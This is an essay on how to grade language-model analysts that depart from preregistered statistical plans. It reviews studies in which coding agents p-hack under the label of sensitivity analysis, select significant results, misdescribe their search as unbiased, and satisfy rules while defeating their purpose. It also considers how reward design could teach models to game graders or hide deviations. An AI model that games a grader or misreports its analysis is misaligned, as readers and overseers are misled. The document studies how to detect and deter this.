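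Grading a deviation involves both measurable and open-ended tasks. A model can simulate the planned test to find out how often it gives false positives, which resembles the experiments in TasteVal. But we can't use a score to determine whether a rank-based test answers a teacher's question, or whether the researcher would have thought of it if the t-test had given p = 0.03. We can check a model's verdict on those questions only against human opinions, so our confidence in it depends on how good those opinions are.

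### From whole analyses to single deviations

None of these studies gave reviewers a plan and asked them to judge one departure from it, so their numbers don't transfer directly.

The pass rates probably transfer least to grading deviations from a plan. Miao and colleagues told reviewers that choosing a different method "is not a problem" as long as a competent researcher could defend the analysis. This is sensible when there is no plan, but it puts the burden of proof on the reviewer. A grader who required the analyst to show that the planned test had failed would reject many analyses that passed in their study. The reviewers also saw no record of what else the agents had tried and had no planned result to compare with the reported one.

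Disagreement among graders should shrink for some deviations and persist for others. Two statisticians who look at groups of 20 and 80 with very different standard deviations will nearly always accept Welch's test, whereas three statisticians who read a summary of a regression on 35 countries could each object to a different one of its dozens of choices. But to grade the interest researcher's shortened questionnaire, graders must weigh ten items against a loosely defined concept, and they may do no better than Miao and colleagues' reviewers.

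A judge can find every choice defensible and still not know that the analyst selected it for its result. Of the problems with open-ended evaluation, this one carries over most fully, and it applies to one deviation as much as to 100 models. A preregistered plan limits the damage by showing when a finding depends on the deviation. The reviewers in the persona experiment had no such warning.

A direct and fairly easy check would be to have graders read two versions of the quiz study that differ only in which test gave 0.07 and which gave 0.03. Graders could reasonably be more suspicious of a switch that produced a finding than of one that lost it. But they should give the same answer in both versions when asked whether a rank-based test suits these scores better than a t-test. If their answers differ, they are letting the result influence their view of the method, just as an analyst might.

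### Grading disclosure alone

Reviewers agree so little about merit that a grader might do better not to judge it. Under disclosure-only grading, the analyst gets full marks for listing every deviation, saying when and why she made it, and reporting the planned result beside the new one, whether or not her reasons are good.

Grading disclosure alone has advantages. Two graders will usually agree on whether a planned p-value appears in a report, and they need little statistics to check. Analysts have no reason to make a weak justification sound stronger, because it earns the same mark either way. Leaving out a merit score can also improve a grade, since a score barely more accurate than chance can add noise to a reliable measure. In the quiz study, disclosure alone would show readers both p-values and that the researcher knew them when she chose, which is most of what they need to treat the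 finding with caution.

But disclosure-only grading leaves readers to decide what to believe, and most of them have less time than the grader and no access to the data. It also leaves them without help that a grader could easily give. For example, readers of the tutoring study who lack statistical training might think the truth lies somewhere between its two p-values, and a grader can tell them to rely on the one from Welch's test.

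A complete list of deviations can also omit analyses that the agent ran but didn't report. An agent that fits 100 models and reports one has no deviation to disclose if its plan was vague enough to permit all of them. A grader would have to require a record of every analysis the agent ran. Bertran and colleagues add that analysts who use AI should publish their exact prompts, as they would their code and data. Publishing the prompts would have exposed the instruction to search for support, which the most aggressive analysts were told to keep out of their reports.

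It is more workable to require disclosure from everyone and judge a deviation's merit only where it affects the conclusion. If the planned test suits the data and its result agrees with the reported one, the grader can record the deviation and move on. If the results disagree, the grader keeps the planned result as the main one unless the analyst has shown that the planned test failed and that the replacement was the obvious remedy. The tutoring researcher's Welch result would meet this standard. The quiz researcher would get full marks for disclosure, but her t-test would remain the main analysis.

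The grader would still have to check the planned test's assumptions when the analyst reports no deviations. Some cases, such as the students who watched the recorded lecture, would also remain open because the answer depends on what the study was for. A journal can print both results and let its readers argue, but a developer who needs a single number to reward or penalise a model's analysis can't leave the question open.

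## Grading deviations when the analyst is a language model

A developer who rewards a model for a weak justification makes the model more likely to write similar ones in later analyses, whereas a journal that accepts the same justification publishes one misleading paper. Researchers already delegate analysis to models. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run analysis code on their own.

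If a developer rewards a model whenever a grader accepts its reason for leaving the plan, the model could learn to describe ceiling effects convincingly, whether or not the ceiling mattered. It could learn to look for violations that are real but harmless, such as slight skew in two groups of 200, because a grader who checks will find the skew. If rejected deviations lowered its score, it could also learn to run the planned Student's test on the tutoring data without mentioning the variances, because the grader would then have no deviation to reject.

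Agents can satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose even when nobody trains them to. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents chose which measurements to order. The researchers had registered a cap on repeat orders, and in trial runs the agents stayed within it by proposing new names, most of them non-viable. The researchers withdrew the cap before the main run.

### Rewards and penalties for claiming a violation

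An invented example shows how the size of a reward or penalty changes what a model learns. Suppose the planned test's assumptions fail badly in 10% of studies, and the analyst always reports this. In half of the other studies, it makes a spurious claim, citing a violation that did not occur or did not matter. The grader accepts 90% of the real claims and 30% of the spurious ones. In 1,000 studies, that gives:

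| | Claims made | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100 | 90 |
| Spurious | 450 | 135 |

The grader is three times as likely to accept a real claim as a spurious one, but the analyst makes so many more spurious claims that 135 of the 225 accepted deviations (60%) are spurious.

A penalty can change this. Let g be what the analyst gains from an accepted deviation, compared with following the plan, and let L be what it loses from a rejected one. The average payoffs are:

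spurious claim: 0.3g − 0.7L

real claim: 0.9g − 0.1L

A spurious claim loses on average if L is above 0.43g, and a real claim still pays if L is below 9g. A model that maximises its reward would therefore make only real claims at any penalty between those limits. For a grader who accepts real claims with probability t and spurious ones with probability f, the limits are g × f/(1 − f) and g × t/(1 − t):

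| Real claims accepted | Spurious claims accepted | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.43g to 9g |
| 80% | 50% | g to 4g |
| 70% | 60% | 1.5g to 2.3g |
| 60% | 60% | None |

The wide range in the first row assumes that the analyst knows which of its claims are real. With a penalty of 2g, a claim is worth making only if the grader is more than two-thirds likely to accept it, so the analyst has to be at least 61% sure that the violation is real and harmful. With a penalty of 5g, it has to be 89% sure. Under a heavy penalty, an honest but uncertain analyst therefore learns to keep a plan that is probably broken.

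The 30% is also an average, and training will favour whichever spurious claims pass most often. Suppose the grader accepts claims about slight skew 80% of the time. With a penalty of g, which was enough to deter the average spurious claim, the analyst now gains 0.6g on average from each of these. If the analyst made this claim in all 900 studies without a real violation, 89% of the accepted deviations would be spurious. The developer therefore has to keep measuring the grader's accuracy as the analyst changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) is about this kind of problem, in which an AI judge's errors depend on the version of the agent it evaluates.

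The gain g needs as much care as the penalty. If an accepted deviation earns only the mark for following the plan, g is zero, and every deviation risks a loss with no chance of a gain. The developer can fix this by lowering the mark for following a plan whose test has failed. In the tutoring study, a program that simulates the planned test could deduct these marks without a grader.

The same program could reject claims about harmless violations. If it removed two-thirds of the spurious claims and none of the real ones, the grader would accept 45 spurious claims instead of 135, and the spurious share of accepted deviations would fall from 60% to 33%.

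### How models behave as analysts

The example assumes that the analyst often makes spurious claims. Nobody seems to have measured how often models do this when they have a plan, but several studies have measured how models choose and describe analyses when the prompt favours a particular kind of result.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents analysed four published political science datasets with null or near-null results. According to a summary in Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests to produce significant results, calling this scientific misconduct. But they searched systematically through specifications when a prompt presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. The estimates grew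 most where the research design left the most choices open.

This is awkward for a grader, who has good reason to ask for a sensitivity analysis. The interest researcher runs the same code whether she reports all 56 correlations, which is informative, or only the largest, which is misleading. An agent's refusal to "p-hack" is therefore little protection if it will run the same search under a respectable name and then choose which results to report.

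Newer agents select results under much milder pressure. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 2,000-participant trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to discuss its exploratory nature. The share of datasets on which an agent reported p ≤ 0.05 ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for GPT-6-Luna. The trials had 18 outcomes, and testing each once would give at least one significant result in at most about 60% of datasets. GPT-6-Luna must therefore have also searched subgroups or regression models.

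Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on new datasets with no effect and got false positives 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as expected from a valid 5% test. A grader who simulated the reported test would find nothing wrong with it, because the excess false positives came from how the agent had chosen the test.

Some older findings about biased agents do not hold for newer models. When Miao, Pritchard and Zou assigned agents opposing beliefs about immigration, the agents reached opposing conclusions. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its assigned belief. Yet GPT-6-Luna found an "effect" in 98% of the null datasets, so an agent can be unaffected by its assigned belief and still be biased towards significant results.

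Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, also found that a stated belief barely moved the estimates, but an instruction to select results that supported the hypothesis had a large effect on one agent's conclusions. They used the immigration data again, with 20 runs per agent under each prompt:

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to seek support |
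|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significant in the predicted direction | 19% | 26% | 23% | 25% |
| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but its verdicts went from 10% support to 90%. A grader who compared only the planned and reported tests would miss this, because the agent changed how it turned its estimates into a conclusion.

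The agents wrote their own plans, and Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated a rule, such as declaring support if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Under the instruction to seek support, eight did. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. Only three runs loosened a criterion, for instance by treating p = 0.10 as support.

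Missing rules can't fully explain the verdicts. Of the 18 runs that declared support, at most 12 had plans without a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also declared support. Writing a rule into the plan evidently did not stop the agent from reaching the requested verdict. A program that applied the rule to the estimates would have been a better safeguard.

Omission is the harder problem for a developer, because neither RegCheck nor a human grader can find a deviation from a rule that the plan never stated. The developer should therefore require certain fields in every plan, including the decision rule, or have someone other than the analyst write it.

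Instructions can also push a model towards too much doubt. In their own experiment, Balani and Panda gave a model fixed summaries of statistical results, with 30 responses for each combination of summary and instruction. An AI judge that knew the correct interpretation then checked whether each response had reached it. The share of responses with a wrong interpretation was:

| Results in the summary | Neutral | Asked for honesty | Told to seek significance | Told to be brutally critical |
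|---|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect due to a confounder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, sample too small | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

When the effect was genuine, the critical instruction led the model to treat a consistent, significant result as suspect. With the small sample, the instruction to seek significance mostly made the model too confident that there was no effect, rather than leading it to false discoveries. No instruction changed its interpretation of the confounded result, which was marked in the summary as failing a robustness check. The model interpreted numbers that someone else had computed, so the study is weak evidence of how it would analyse raw data.

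The results matter for graders as well as analysts. A developer who worries about spurious claims might tell an AI grader to be as sceptical as possible. If the grader then rejected real violations as readily as this model rejected a genuine effect, almost any penalty would make even real claims not worth making. Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found a similar tendency in models asked to review excerpts from methods sections. The models almost never gave false reassurance, but they often recommended revising sound text. Their verdicts on identical excerpts also differed between products, and between a company's consumer app and its programming interface.

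### What a log can show about timing

A complete log contains every file the agent opened, every command it ran and every output it received. A grader can tell from the log whether the agent had seen the main result before it changed the analysis, and how many analyses it ran, neither of which a paper usually reports.

Suppose an agent analysing the tutoring data computes the standard deviations and records a switch to Welch's test before it compares the groups' averages. Nothing it had seen by then could have revealed which test would give a finding. But the agent can just as easily run one command that prints the averages, the standard deviations and both p-values together. Switching to Welch's test would still be right, though a grader could no longer tell from the log whether the choice was outcome-blind.

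Developers can enforce the safer order. *CONFIRM* (2026) describes a system for brain-imaging studies in which a model turns a question into a machine-readable plan. Before anything reads the outcome data, the system freezes the plan and computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Fixed scripts then run the analysis, and the model only drafts the summary. If a required check fails, the system withholds the claim, and the model may propose a revised analysis of the same question. A grader would need to know how many revisions came before the one that passed.

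A hash proves that a plan has not changed since the hash was computed, but not when that was. *Scientific Agents* (2026) discloses this problem in its own study. Its plan file has a timestamp about 35 minutes before the first main run, but the researchers did not add the file to version control until the next morning, so the evidence for the timing is that timestamp and the project's own log. An agent that can write files can often change their timestamps too, so the log should be kept where the agent can't edit it.

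The date of a change is more useful if the log also records what the analyst knew at the time. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* groups its deviations by what the researchers knew when they made them. They restarted a failed run and postponed a deadline before they had read any verdict from the affected datasets. They later decided to analyse one dataset before the data from another had arrived, and noted that they already knew the first one's results. A grader can dismiss the restart as a source of bias and look more closely at the later decision.

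Even an authentic log can omit relevant earlier runs, because it covers only the session it records. A user can run an agent twenty times and submit the session with the best result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, warns that another run takes seconds, costs pennies and often leaves no visible trace in the published work. In her preregistration template, researchers therefore report how many versions of a prompt they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration can't protect an analysis that relies on a model's outputs, because researchers can run and revise it at will once the model is available. Its title suggests a stricter approach, committing to the analysis before the model that will carry it out exists.

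The agent may also know the result from its training. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage in New Jersey, Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the original paper in 18.7% of its logs. An agent that recognises a dataset may know roughly what each analysis will show before it opens a file, yet its log would still look outcome-blind.

Counting the analyses in a log doesn't fully correct for selection either. In Alizadeh and colleagues' neutral runs, Claude Code's plans implied an average of about 20 models, but it produced about 53 usable estimates, so the plan is a poor guide to the count. A grader could take the count from the log and require a smaller p-value to allow for that many tests, but the agent might have stopped sooner or searched longer with different data. This is why agents' own corrections for multiple tests did not restore valid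 error rates in Gunsilius and colleagues' study.

An agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence than its commands. In one run on the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna tested six measures of support for welfare. After the first regression, it described the remaining tests as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then led with the measure that had "the clearest negative estimate". The grader could see the contradiction only because the log contained both remarks. If a developer penalised the second remark, the model might learn to leave it out. Grading what the agent opened, ran and received is safer, because the software around the agent can record these whatever the agent writes.

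### Running the analyst again

Nobody can find out whether the quiz researcher would have switched to ranks if her t-test had given p = 0.03, because she can't forget the result she saw and start again. A language model can be rerun from the start with no memory of the earlier result, and Gunsilius and colleagues use such reruns to estimate how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depends on its results.

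Their method keeps the agent's original analysis as a program and draws many random subsamples of the data. They run the program on each and sort the subsamples by whether the p-value is at least as small as the one the agent reported. They then give the subsamples to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and count how often each copy chooses the same analysis. The selection multiplier is

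multiplier = how often the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is that small / how often it chooses the analysis overall

and the corrected p-value is the reported one times the multiplier. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, the multiplier is 1.

In the run with the "breadth check", the agent reported p = 0.0123. Copies of it chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 subsamples where the p-value was at least that small, and in 32 of 500 where it was larger. This gives a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030. The finding survived the correction, but the difference in how often the copies chose the analysis contradicts the agent's denial that results had driven its search.

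The correction worked well in the simulations with no effect, where the share of false positives for GPT-6-Luna fell from 98% to 5.1%. But it needs many reruns, 640 for each dataset, and it produced no estimate for 19 of 99 datasets because no rerun chose the original analysis again. It also relies on agents to describe their analyses accurately and on the user to write the prompt without looking at the data. A plan gives more power for less work. In trials with a real effect on employment, a test specified in advance detected it 79% of the time, while the corrected test rejected its null hypothesis only 49.5% of the time.

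A grader could adapt the idea to a single deviation. For the quiz study, a program could generate 200 sets of scores with the same ceiling effect, half with a significant t-test and half without. The grader would give each set, along with the original plan, to a fresh copy of the agent. If the agent switched to ranks in 60 of the 100 sets where the t-test was not significant but in only 15 of the others, its decision would depend heavily on the result, whatever reason it gave. If it switched equally often in both groups, the grader could set aside concerns about selection and consider only whether ranks suit the question.

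### Simulated data with planted violations

The reward example depends on how often the grader accepts real claims and how often it accepts spurious ones. These rates are hard to get from published studies, but simulated data can provide them because whoever writes the simulation knows which assumptions fail and whether an effect exists.

Two existing benchmarks come close to testing how a language model handles deviations from a plan. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) edits real tables to plant a problem, such as corrupted values or a disguised label for missing data. One program checks that the problem is detectable, and another computes the correct answer. Six models answered 83.8% of the questions about data quality correctly. But each question pointed the model to a particular kind of problem, whereas an analyst with a plan has to notice the problem unprompted.

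Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, trained a model to choose its own statistical tests. They generated 8,642 tasks with simulated data, some containing missing values or extreme observations, and ran the appropriate test on each dataset to obtain a reference p-value. During training, 90% of the reward depended on how close the model's p-value came to the reference, and 10% on its conclusion. To measure closeness, they converted each p-value to a z-score, capped at 5:

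p-value score = exp(−|model's z − reference z|)

If the tutoring study were one of these tasks, Welch's p-value of 0.10 (z = 1.64) would be the reference. A model that ran Student's test and reported 0.01 (z = 2.58) would score 0.39 out of 1. No grader would read its justification, so a persuasive one would not raise its score.

The training carried over to real data. On 425 tasks drawn from economics, biology and medicine, the trained model beat GPT-5.4, and its success rate was on average 21% higher, in relative terms, than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. In one of these tasks, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme observations but ran a linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery. These two competitors are no longer the strongest models, but the example shows that identifying a violation and acting on it are separate skills.

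Neither benchmark gives the model a preregistered plan, so neither tests whether it knows when to keep one. A benchmark for deviations could do so with cases like these, each starting from a plan to run Student's test:

| Simulated data | Right response |
|---|---|
| Groups of 20 and 80 with equal variances | Keep the plan |
| Groups of 50 and 50, one with twice the standard deviation | Keep the plan and mention the difference |
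| Groups of 20 and 80, the smaller with twice the standard deviation | Switch to Welch's test |
| Two groups of 40 with a ceiling effect | Keep the t-test as the main result and report the alternatives |

The benchmark should include versions of each case where the planned test gives a finding and versions where it doesn't. An analyst that switches tests more often after a disappointing result is selecting for findings, even if every switch has a respectable reason.

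The first two cases, where the plan is sound, matter as much as the third, where a violation is harmful. If every dataset contained a harmful violation, an analyst that always deviated would get full marks. If only 10% did, an analyst that never deviated would be right 90% of the time. The benchmark should therefore report separately the share of harmful violations the analyst handled correctly and the share of sound plans it kept.

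Scoring also has to allow for chance. Even if the true variances are equal, the standard deviation in a group of 20 will exceed that in a group of 80 by 30% or more in about 6% of datasets. An analyst that switches to Welch's test in such a case is acting reasonably on the evidence it has. Even a valid test gives some false positives, so a developer should compare the analyst's p-value with that of a suitable test, as Miao, Mu and colleagues do, or average over many datasets, rather than penalise every false positive.

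Real data can make the cases more realistic. Gunsilius and colleagues took two published randomised experiments and shuffled the treatment labels, which removed any real effect but kept the participants' actual answers. A benchmark could do the same and then plant a violation, for example by doubling each score's distance from the average in the smaller group. The same datasets could also test the grader. It would read real and spurious justifications for deviating from the plan on those datasets, and a program would count how many of each it accepted.

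Good results on planted violations would not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. A trained model may learn the kinds of violation in the benchmark but miss other problems, such as an ambiguous attention check. It may also recognise simulated data and be more careful with them. A designer can score the choice between a t-test and a rank-based test only after stating the study's question exactly, and many real plans do not state their question exactly.
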